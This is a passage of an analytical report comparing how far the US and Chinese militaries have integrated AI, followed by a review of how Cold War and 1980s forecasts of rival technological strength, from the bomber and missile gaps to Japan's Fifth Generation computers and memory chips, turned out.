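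It is hard to know how far to trust these articles. Criticising the PLA can damage an author's career, and censors can remove articles, so the real problems may be worse than they describe. But some authors gain by describing a shortage. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association wrote the harshest criticism of Chinese sensors, and went on to ask for government funding. Bresnick thinks one group at Tsinghua University exaggerated when it wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy". All the articles are at least four years old, from before China had strong language models.

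More recently, the Pentagon reached a similar view in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a report that Congress requires every year. According to the report, the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for AI in 2024 and experimenting with different systems, while AI and uncrewed systems were appearing more often in its exercises. The Pentagon has reasons to describe its main rival as strong, so its description of the PLA as still experimenting is more credible than a claim of rapid progress would be.

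The PLA seems to have made progress since then. According to a summary by the Syrian state news agency SANA, the US-China commission that advises Congress wrote in November 2026 that the PLA's 2026 drills had included AI for recognising targets and dividing them among weapons, and software to support commanders' decisions. That would put some systems past the prototype stage, but an exercise can involve only a few selected units. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately quantify how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

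The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, concludes that China is the "most capable competitor" in AI and aims to replace the United States as world leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. This ranks China above other rivals and describes its goal, but does not show how many PLA units can use AI in a fight.

The PLA may also have better tools than China's own companies can build. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence. The lag between the two countries' companies is therefore a poor estimate of the lag between their military laboratories.

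### American targets, use and results

On 9 January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the AI Acceleration Strategy. Its premise was that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes how the strategy is supposed to work:

1. The Pentagon runs seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, uses AI agents to help plan and manage battles. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology developers.
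2. Within 30 days, every military department, combatant command and defence agency has to name at least three projects of its own that follow the same model.
3. A board meets monthly to remove obstacles. It can waive internal rules on testing, security approval and contracting, though not requirements set by law.
4. Leaders rank the projects by speed and impact.

The strategy also sets the 30-day target for bringing in new commercial models. All of these are instructions, and they don't show whether anyone has followed them. The institute considers enforcement the hardest problem, because offices may refuse to share their data and may still approve systems as slowly as before. The Cipher Brief adds that the strategy came with no extra money.

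Evidence about the American forces looks much stronger if we mix up plans, use and results, so the table lists them separately. It includes the figures already given for the Maven targeting system and the Pentagon's chatbot platform.

| American programme | Announced target | Reported use | Tested effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Permanent programme with its own budget | More than 100,000 users; support for strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran | About 20 people matched a targeting staff of 2,000, but in an exercise; error rates unknown |
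| GenAI.mil chatbots | Experiments with AI across the whole workforce | About 1.5 million users, though possibly not daily ones | Unknown |
| New commercial models | Available within 30 days of release | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI agents for managing battles | Support from campaign planning to execution | Unknown | Unknown |

GAO does not run the programmes, so its audits are more independent. In 2022 it found that only about a tenth of the Army's AI projects had become procurement programmes. In China, CSET found that most of the public contracts and requests were small. Both forces had many experiments and few large purchases, although GAO was counting American projects from a few years earlier.

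The American forces have also had trouble keeping access to the best commercial models, even those made by American companies. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Talks later broke down because the company would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step it had never taken against an American company, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides its models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so troops could not use them on equipment that has lost its connection.

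A shortage of skilled people is another limit. The Army sends some officers to study AI and then returns them to ordinary units. According to the Modern War Institute, these officers have done worse in promotions than the rest of the Army because they are in training during the years when they should be completing the assignments required for promotion. The Army created a separate career path for AI officers in December 2025, which may help. Access to data is also an obstacle, and CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) identifies it as critical to wider use of AI tools that help commanders plan and decide.

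### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine, which has no frontier model, is the best example of a country that uses AI in war without leading in research. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had shown how to integrate AI into autonomous drone operations and adapt it during a war, and that the United States was still learning to do the same. Ukrainian forces also use Delta, a system that Probasco and colleagues group with Maven as AI support for military decisions.

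Jamming helps to explain this. Both sides block the radio links between drones and their pilots, so software that can steer a drone for the last part of its flight is immediately useful. Ukrainian troops find out within days whether an update works, much sooner than most armed forces could in peacetime, and they can tell the developers. Claims about how often such drones hit their targets still call for caution, because many come from manufacturers or from officials seeking foreign support.

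In its Iran campaign, the United States used AI in a much larger organisation. American officials have said that Maven was used for targeting and that Transportation Command's staff used logistics applications they had built themselves. Both were part of routine operations rather than demonstrations. But the accuracy of the targeting is still unknown, and Iran is a much weaker opponent than China.

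The American defence analyst Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI are reducing the advantage the United States has had from stealth aircraft and precision weapons, because smaller countries can now afford capable weapons. If he is right, a large lead in AI models would give the United States a smaller military advantage than its earlier technological leads did.

### What does it matter that the PLA has not fought?

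The PLA has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, apart from the border clashes that followed. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) is named after a Chinese phrase for the complacency of an army that has been at peace too long. As a result of the lack of fighting, nobody, including China's leaders, has seen the PLA's AI systems or its current command structure work in a war. PLA engineers also have less realistic data for training target-recognition models.

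The PLA's untested weapons may still work very well, and it can learn from other countries' wars. The Pentagon reports that the PLA is studying how both sides use AI in Ukraine. The PLA also trains against professional "blue forces", units that copy American equipment and tactics. According to SANA's summary, the US-China commission thinks records of how Russian drones performed in Ukraine could help Chinese developers.

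Copying lessons can take time, however. *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, notes that the PLA had invested heavily in AI-enabled drones, swarms and large reconnaissance drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The war then gave a large role to small, cheap drones, so some of China's early spending on military AI probably went to systems for a different kind of war.

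American experience is also limited, because the United States has not recently fought an enemy that could jam its networks, sink its ships and strike its bases on the scale that China could. Jones and colleagues note that any armed force, including the American one, would struggle in a war against another major power.

### Does central direction make the PLA faster?

People who argue that China adopts military AI faster point first to its political system. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that Chinese leaders can set a goal, align companies and universities behind it, and remove barriers to military contracts. The PLA then acquires a commercial technique through a small purchase and spreads it through follow-up contracts and changes in doctrine. An American defence secretary has to persuade or pressure many separate offices and companies to do the same.

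Some evidence fits this. Many private companies sell AI to the PLA, and suppliers often have only three to six months to deliver. The notice from Anhui seeking DeepSeek's models is from March 2025, about two months after the company released R1, the model that made it famous. The Cipher Brief also reports that, according to an American think tank, DeepSeek has become part of the PLA's effort to modernise military healthcare.

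This evidence is about buying, though, and the argument depends on what happens afterwards. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion is why private companies win so many contracts. Many of the requests also exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, a restriction that Probasco and colleagues contrast with practice in Ukraine. The Modern War Institute article makes the same case about Chinese adoption as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's author, whom it cites, so the two should not count as independent findings.

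The opposite argument is that the PLA's command culture slows adoption. Each PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. Jones and colleagues argue that this could cause confusion in combat and discourage officers from acting quickly on their own. They expect the PLA to have particular difficulty with dynamic targeting, which is finding and striking targets that were not in the original plan. Systems like Maven are meant to speed up this work, but they would help less if an officer had to wait for two superiors to agree.

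The party has made matters worse by purging many senior commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Jones and colleagues are not sure whether the replacements are good at fighting or merely loyal. Jones and colleagues also describe corruption that could leave the PLA with defective equipment and falsified training certificates. If certificates are false, even the PLA's leaders may not know which units can use their AI systems.

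Doctrine also changes slowly. According to the Pentagon, the PLA issued one generation of operational doctrine in 1999 and began the next in November 2020, and its leaders have complained that they cannot make rolling updates. AI models can change several times a year. Units may experiment with new tools between updates, but they would have little official guidance on how to fight with them.

Jones and colleagues interviewed people from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. They set out to find weaknesses because they think other analysts concentrate on strengths. Their sources work for governments that are wary of China, and most encounters at sea or in the air would not reveal much about AI. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a wide range of opinion among specialists on whether the PLA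 can carry out modern military operations.

Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA is interested in AI decision tools partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. This gives it a stronger reason than most armed forces to buy such tools, but the same distrust may make officers afraid to overrule a machine that is wrong. The PLA's official newspaper has long insisted that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep that promise.

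Each argument is probably right about different uses of AI. Central direction should help most with tools that don't affect an officer's authority, such as translation, image analysis and predicting repairs, since political commissars have little reason to object to them. Command culture should matter more when a system's value depends on junior officers acting quickly on what it shows them. Michael Horowitz's theory of military innovation likewise predicts that, in any armed force, the uses that require the least organisational change spread fastest.

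### A Chinese view

Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that both countries have already integrated AI widely into their weapons and support systems. He thinks the effects so far have been fairly limited for individual weapons and units, and larger where AI helps commanders combine intelligence and direct several services at once. He worries most about nuclear deterrence, because better AI surveillance could make one side fear that it would lose its nuclear weapons in a first strike.

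Qi also thinks the fear of falling behind is itself harmful, because each side feels pressured by the other's new systems and spends more in response, so both could "win the race but lose security". He proposes a communication channel used only to check whether a dangerous AI malfunction is real, faked or spreading, leaving arguments about blame for later.

Qi's claim of wide integration is stronger than the Pentagon's description of a PLA that was still experimenting in 2024. Both could be true if Qi counts any weapon that contains some AI and the Pentagon means new ways of fighting. Qi gives no figures for either country, and as a Chinese academic he probably could not publish secret ones if he had them.

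### The two forces compared

The measures that would best show military integration are mostly missing for both countries.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units that routinely use AI | Unknown; user counts only | Unknown |
| Training on current systems | Unknown | Unknown; some training records may be false |
| Time from a new model to use in the field | Target of 30 days; actual time unknown | Suppliers often have three to six months to deliver; time to reach units unknown |
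| Results against a realistic opponent | Exercises take place; results mostly secret | Exercises take place; results secret |
| Use in war | Large-scale use in Iran; effect of AI unknown | None |

The American forces are probably ahead in routine use of AI. They have used it throughout a real campaign, while the Pentagon and many of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study have described the PLA as less advanced. The evidence does not support an estimate of the lead in months or years. The PLA could have narrowed the gap since 2024 without outsiders noticing.

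Some of the apparent American lead may come from the United States disclosing more than China. Pentagon officials announce user numbers because they want Congress to pay for the programme. If the PLA had a similar system with 100,000 users, it would have little reason to say so. The war in Iran is better evidence than the user counts because it tested whether American forces would rely on these systems in wartime. American figures for how long it takes to field a new model may become available first, since officials must measure this under the January strategy.

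## How did judgements about earlier technology races turn out?

Outsiders can check many older judgements about technology, which they can't yet do for most judgements about military AI. The United States has declassified its Cold War forecasts of Soviet strength, and satellite photographs, archives and arms-control records have since shown what the Soviet Union had. Most of the forecasts come from National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). We can compare the warnings about Japan's challenge in the 1980s with sales figures and with what the Japanese projects produced.

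### The Soviet atomic bomb

After 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its analysts tried to predict when the Soviet Union would build one. In July 1948, their *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, available on Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

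The forecast did not change as the test approached. A history published by the CIA dates the forecast's last appearance to a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test, but the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, found a later one. Three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test in September, CIA analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The test had taken place three weeks earlier, and American aircraft had already collected its radioactive dust, but these analysts had little contact with the people doing scientific intelligence.

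The analysts admitted they could not tell how far the Soviet project had got. They had learned that Soviet leaders were unhappy with its progress in the summer of 1947, and they consulted geologists about uranium, the raw material that limited how quickly anyone could build a bomb. Soviet scientists saved time by copying an American design that spies had passed to them. The CIA had warned that a ten-year forecast of Soviet production was "at best educated guesswork", but such a warning does not help a government that plans around a wrong date. The surprise helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending.

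### The bomber gap

Five years later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. At a 1955 air display in Moscow, the Soviet Union showed its new long-range jet bomber, the M-4, which the Americans called the Bison. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the episode, about 10 aircraft flew past the stand more than once in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some aircraft in any fleet are always under repair, analysts inferred that the Soviet Union might have up to 40. The 10 were probably all the Bisons in existence.

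The forecasts were less accurate than the count. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, another heavy bomber, in January 1956. It forecast about 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959, which would have required about 15 new aircraft a month. Later estimates for 1959 were much lower. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, compared two of them for the White House.

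| Date of the estimate | Forecast of Soviet heavy bombers in 1959 |
|---|---|
| March 1956 | About 700 |
| November 1957 (including tankers) | 250–450 |
| December 1958 (including tankers) | 100–150 |

The Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that it used as refuelling tankers, according to the historian and former intelligence analyst Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

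The 1956 forecast was too high mainly because the analysts had little evidence about Soviet production. They wrote that they therefore had to rely on judgements about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They concluded that the Soviet Union would need a large bomber fleet to attack the United States. They also listed ways this could be wrong, including that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

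Aerial photographs did not immediately correct US forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers. U-2 spy planes first flew over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. The US Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the planes found none at nine bomber bases, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The photographs did not show how many bombers the Soviet Union wanted, and sixteen months later US intelligence agencies were still forecasting that it would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960.

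The same analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's medium bombers, which could reach Europe and Asia but could not fly to most of the United States and back. They expected the number of jet medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice that many. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival shares one's own priorities. American planners worried most about an attack on the United States. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) explains that Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and gave priority to threats near their own borders.

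### The missile gap

The next alarm was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Between 1954 and March 1957, American analysts estimated that the first Soviet ICBMs would become operational in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October, the analysts changed their estimate to 1958 or 1959, which was less accurate.

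In December 1957, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* forecast up to 10 prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 missiles about a year later, and 500 missiles two or at most three years after the prototypes. Garthoff reads this as 500 by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four launchers. The wording allows a date as late as mid-1962, when the Soviet Union had only 38 launchers.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a formerly secret CIA study, compares the February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The table adds the agencies' September 1961 forecast.

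| Date | Agreed forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Agreed estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The reasoning behind the February 1960 forecast went roughly like this:

1. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, so it would probably deploy it widely.
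2. It had carried out 25 tests by August 1959, when an expert panel had expected 30 to 40, so the programme was steady rather than a crash effort.
3. One factory could supply the number of missiles at the bottom of the range, and two factories the number at the top.
4. Soviet leaders would want enough missiles to deter an attack and to strike first if they thought one was coming.

Step 1 was wrong. The SS-6 was huge and used extremely cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller missile, the SS-7. The analysts were careful about the later steps, but the forecast was still wrong. They were also too sure of their range. In a copy of the estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies disagree about where between 140 and 200 the figure for mid-1961 would fall, all far above the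 actual figure of four.

Much of the argument was about how to interpret a lack of evidence. By April 1960 a working group had evaluated about 95 possible Soviet ICBM deployment sites and could confirm only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that the forecast missile programme would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, whom the agencies should have noticed. The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. U-2 planes had covered only part of the country, so either side could have been right.

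On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was on its way to photograph two of the suspected missile sites, and the flights ended. The next American estimate of Soviet missile strength, in August, contained 36 dissenting footnotes and three different forecasts for mid-1963. The Army and Navy expected 200 launchers, the director of the CIA expected 400, and the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles and bombers built in response, expected 700. The lowest forecast was more than twice the real number.

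Better evidence ended the dispute. An American satellite took the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 satellites had found the first confirmed ICBM sites under construction. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. In June the American intelligence agencies still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. On 21 September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The range they forecast for mid-1963 included the actual figure of 91. The Air Force again dissented and expected about 250.

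The analysts had underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force, and they made the same mistake with the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that threatened Europe and Asia. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union wanted about 250 launchers for these missiles, but it built 709.

### Forecasts that ran low in the 1960s

By the early 1970s, many people believed that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and then spent too much in response. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, set out this theory and rejected it in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) and *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974).

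Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, which US defence secretaries had published from 1962 onwards, with the forces that the Soviet Union later deployed. In 42 of the 51 cases, the Soviet force equalled or exceeded the top of the forecast range. The forecasters did not foresee how quickly the Soviet Union would build. According to Garthoff, it had 209 ICBM launchers between 1963 and 1965 and 1,450 by 1971, the number that the Air Force had once forecast for 1966.

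US officials misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the Soviet Union had decided it had lost the race in numbers and was not trying to compete. After the missile gap, it was easy to believe that the Soviet Union would accept a smaller force.

Critics replied that the period Wohlstetter studied began just after the worst overestimates, and that he counted missiles and aircraft but not their quality. They also pointed to American fears about Soviet missile defences, which turned out to be exaggerated but helped to justify putting several warheads on each American missile. They were right that his results do not show that underestimates are normal. But he was attacking the theory that the United States always overestimated, and a decade of low forecasts is enough to refute that.

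His 51 cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, closer to two or three independent tests than to 51. Most concern the same Soviet build-up in successive years, so one mistake about when it would stop could have made dozens of forecasts too low.

### Team B

Low forecasts led to a new challenge from people who thought the CIA was too relaxed. In 1976 a board that advised the president on intelligence persuaded George Bush, then director of the CIA, to let panels of outside experts, which became known as Team B, study the same evidence as the official analysts. One panel examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another examined Soviet air defences, and a third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives.

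According to extracts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), the panel on objectives thought the official estimates suffered from rivalry between agencies and from looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also found no evidence of a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested that one might already be in service. The Air Force had argued similarly about missile sites in 1960.

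The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* concluded that outside review was legitimate and that Team B made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It also concluded that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one part of the range of expert opinion, so its hawkish conclusions were not surprising. The committee did not try to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union.

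Ten years later, Pipes defended the panel in *Team B*, arguing that American strategic thinking had moved towards the panel's view. That shows the panel was influential, but not that it was accurate. By the late 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the arms researcher Pavel Podvig, reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The real figure was about 6,400. Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force and that the window never existed.

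The official forecasts were also too high. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. Team B had pushed the agencies towards even higher estimates.

### How large was the Soviet economy?

The CIA also estimated the size of the Soviet economy, partly to judge what military threats it could support, according to Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. By the mid-1980s its figures put Soviet national product at a little over half of America's. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it was about 34% of America's in 1990. The CIA's figure was probably too high mainly because shoddy goods that customers cannot refuse are hard to price. Counting a Soviet car as equivalent to an American one, for example, makes the Soviet economy look larger than it was.

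The agency had made a different mistake about military spending. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet national product spent on defence, from 6–8% to 11–13%, after learning that Soviet weapons cost far more than it had assumed. The revision meant that Soviet industry was less efficient than the CIA had thought, not that the Soviet Union had twice as many weapons.

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, critics accused the CIA of missing the most important event in its field. *The CIA Vindicated*, an article in The National Interest, quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who said the agency had failed in its "single, overriding defining mission". The article defends the agency by quoting its warnings from the 1980s. In one, the CIA predicted that the regime's efforts to deal with its many problems would dominate Soviet domestic affairs for the rest of the decade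 "and well beyond". In another, it called the prospects for Mikhail Gorbachev's strategy over the next five years "mixed at best".

The CIA also points out that it published 86 unclassified papers on the Soviet economy through Congress between 1962 and 1987, so anyone can check what it said. Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) also questions the idea that economists and the CIA failed to see the Soviet economy's decline. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) compares his article with one by Abram Shulsky and Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades and thought the CIA overstated the health of the Soviet economy.

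The CIA's defenders are right that it recognised the Soviet slowdown. Its figures showed growth falling from about 5% a year in the late 1960s to about 2% in the early 1980s. Its critics are right that it overestimated the size of the economy. But neither slow growth nor a small economy implies that a state will collapse, because many poor, stagnant countries survive for decades. Analysts who expected the regime to be dealing with its problems "well beyond" the 1980s recognised that it was weak but didn't predict its collapse.

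### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In the 1980s Americans began to worry about Japan, an ally. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project in 1982 to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason with facts and rules, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry wanted machines that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, compared with perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 for the computers of the time.

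In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could come to dominate computing, and with it much of the world economy. They urged a large American response, including a national centre for what they called knowledge technology. Feigenbaum knew the subject well, but he had also co-founded companies that sold AI software and stood to gain from more spending on AI.

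Western governments and companies responded. Britain's Alvey programme spent about £350 million of public and private money over five years. In the United States, a group of computer companies formed a joint research company, MCC, and the Pentagon's research agency began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion in ten years. The book added to the pressure but can't have prompted all of this, because Japan's announcement had already alarmed people and the British plan and MCC both date from 1982.

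The Japanese project ended in 1992, after spending more than $400 million. Its fastest machines reached the lower end of the speed target, but they could not hold a conversation or translate reliably, and Japan's computer companies did not want them. The engineers had designed special hardware for logic-based programs, but ordinary chips had improved so quickly that cheap general-purpose computers could do similar work. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

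The warnings were wrong because people judged Japan by its plans and its record in other industries. They could not test the machines in 1983 because the machines did not exist. The Western programmes do not explain Japan's failure. They could not make Japan's machines less useful, and Strategic Computing fell well short of its own goals for intelligent machines.

### Memory chips

The alarm about memory chips was based on better evidence. Japanese companies' share of the world market for DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, rose from less than 30% in 1978 to about three-quarters in the second half of the 1980s. Intel, which had built its business on memory, stopped making DRAM in 1985. The following year Japan overtook the United States in total chip sales, and by 1988 it had about half of the world chip market.

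In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, set out why this mattered:

1. American forces depend on better technology to win, and above all on better electronics.
2. The country that leads in semiconductors will lead in electronics.
3. To lead in semiconductors, a country has to make them in large volumes, which requires success in the commercial market.
4. American companies are losing that market.
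5. Leadership in semiconductors will therefore soon move abroad, and American forces will depend on foreign suppliers.

Step 4 was correct. The forecast was wrong because of the assumption in step 3 that success in making memory was the key to the whole industry. Memory chips from different companies are nearly interchangeable, so manufacturers compete on price and quality, and Japanese companies excelled at both. As personal computers spread, more of the profit went to microprocessors, the chips that run programs, and Intel led that market. The United States regained first place in total chip sales in 1993. South Korea overtook Japan in DRAM in the late 1990s, and Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012.

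The board's final conclusion, that American forces would depend on foreign suppliers, has proved more accurate than its fear of Japan. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes them. If Jeffrey Ding is right about diffusion, neither outcome would settle which country was stronger.

### Did American policy make the memory-chip forecast fail?

A forecast can prompt a response that prevents the predicted event. If that happened with memory chips, the people who raised the alarm were more right than they seem. The United States responded in two main ways. In 1986 it made an agreement with Japan to stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost, and the two governments expected foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market to reach about 20% within five years. In 1987, fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a research consortium that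 received about $100 million a year from the Pentagon and a similar amount from its members.

The US-Japan semiconductor agreement and Sematech both had some effect. The foreign share of Japan's chip market was around 10% when the agreement began and reached 20% at the end of 1992. Sematech concentrated on American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, which had been losing ground to Japanese rivals and recovered in the early 1990s.

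But policy probably explains only part of the recovery. Intel's success with microprocessors began before Sematech did. The agreement raised the price of memory, which helped Japanese companies earn large profits for a time. As an unintended result, it also became easier for Samsung and other South Korean companies to enter the market, and they did more than American companies to end Japan's lead in memory. Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s also left its chipmakers with less money to invest.

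In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members of the Sematech consortium with other American chip companies. They found that members cut their own research spending by about 9%, probably because they no longer duplicated each other's work. This suggests that Sematech saved money, but it is weak evidence that the consortium restored American leadership.

Some forecasts may have failed because the country that seemed to be falling behind responded, but this explanation is more plausible for some forecasts than for others. The bomber and missile forecasts predicted the size of a rival's arsenal. The United States sped up production of its B-52 bomber during the bomber gap, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, but that can't explain why there were so few Bison bombers at Soviet bases in 1956. Soviet leaders were dissatisfied with the aircraft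 and soon chose missiles instead. The chip forecast was about relative position, which a country can change by improving its own industry.

An alarm can also help to bring about what it predicts. Garthoff notes that American estimates almost never allowed for Soviet plans being partly a reaction to American ones. In December 1960 the Air Force warned that the Soviet Union might feel it had the advantage within 24 months. The Cuban missile crisis did come in that time, but the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba partly because it was weak in ICBMs. The United States was by then building a much larger missile force, and Soviet leaders probably ordered their own build-up later in the 1960s partly to catch up.

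### Which way did the forecasts err?

The table groups the cases by whether forecasters made the rival look stronger or weaker than it turned out to be.

| Direction of error | Judgement | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival too strong | Soviet heavy bombers, 1956 | About 700 by mid-1959 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Rival too strong | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 |
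| Rival too strong | Backfire bombers, Team B, 1976 | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | About 235 |
| Rival too strong | Soviet ICBM warheads, 1970s | Up to 14,000 by the mid-1980s | About 6,400 |
| Rival too strong | Size of the Soviet economy, 1980s | A little over half of America's | Probably about a third |
| Rival too strong | Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1983 | Dominance in computing | Little commercial use |
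| Rival too weak | Soviet atomic bomb, 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Rival too weak | Soviet jet medium bombers, mid-1950s | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| Rival too weak | Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, 1960 | About 250 | 709 |
| Rival too weak | Soviet missiles and bombers, 1960s | 51 published forecasts | Top of the range too low or only just reached in 42 |
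| Mixed | Japan's memory chips, 1980s | Loss of the market, then lasting Japanese leadership | Market lost; Japan's lead ended in the 1990s |
| About right | Soviet ICBM launchers, September 1961 | 75–125 by mid-1963 | 91 |

We can't use this table to work out how often forecasts of a rival's strength are too high, because the cases were included for being well remembered. People remember errors that caused a public quarrel, cost a lot of money or ended in a shock. The bomber gap caused a quarrel and cost a lot of money, and the Soviet atomic bomb came as a shock.

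Garthoff lists other errors from the 1950s that never became public and had no important influence on policy. Five were overestimates, including forecasts of Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and fighters, and four were underestimates, including those of Soviet military spending and uranium production.

American estimates of the size of the Soviet armed forces in the 1950s missed both a rise and a fall. Throughout the early and middle 1950s, analysts put the number at between 4 and 4.5 million people. The real number rose from less than 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell back to around 4 million by the late 1950s. In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a figure of about 3.6 million, and the CIA found after a new study that he was substantially correct.

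Accurate forecasts are even easier to forget. Few people write about the estimates made from 1954 to 1957, which were nearly right about when the first Soviet ICBMs would appear, or about the March 1963 forecast of 700 to 750 medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, which was within a few per cent of the actual number. The 1963 forecast was much easier to make, because satellites had already found about 600 finished launchers and 75 under construction.

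Nearly all these judgements are also American, and most concern the Soviet Union, which was unusually secretive. Other governments may have erred differently. Garthoff says the limited evidence on Soviet intelligence suggests that it considerably exaggerated how aggressive and capable the West was, but no one has tallied how its forecasts turned out, as Wohlstetter did for the Pentagon's.

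## How have predictions about the AI race itself turned out?

People began making forecasts with specific dates about the United States and China soon after the Chinese government published a national AI plan in July 2017. These forecasts should be easier to check than the Cold War ones, because most AI papers and many models are public. But few forecasters said what they would count as winning, so the same forecast can come true for research papers and fail for frontier models.

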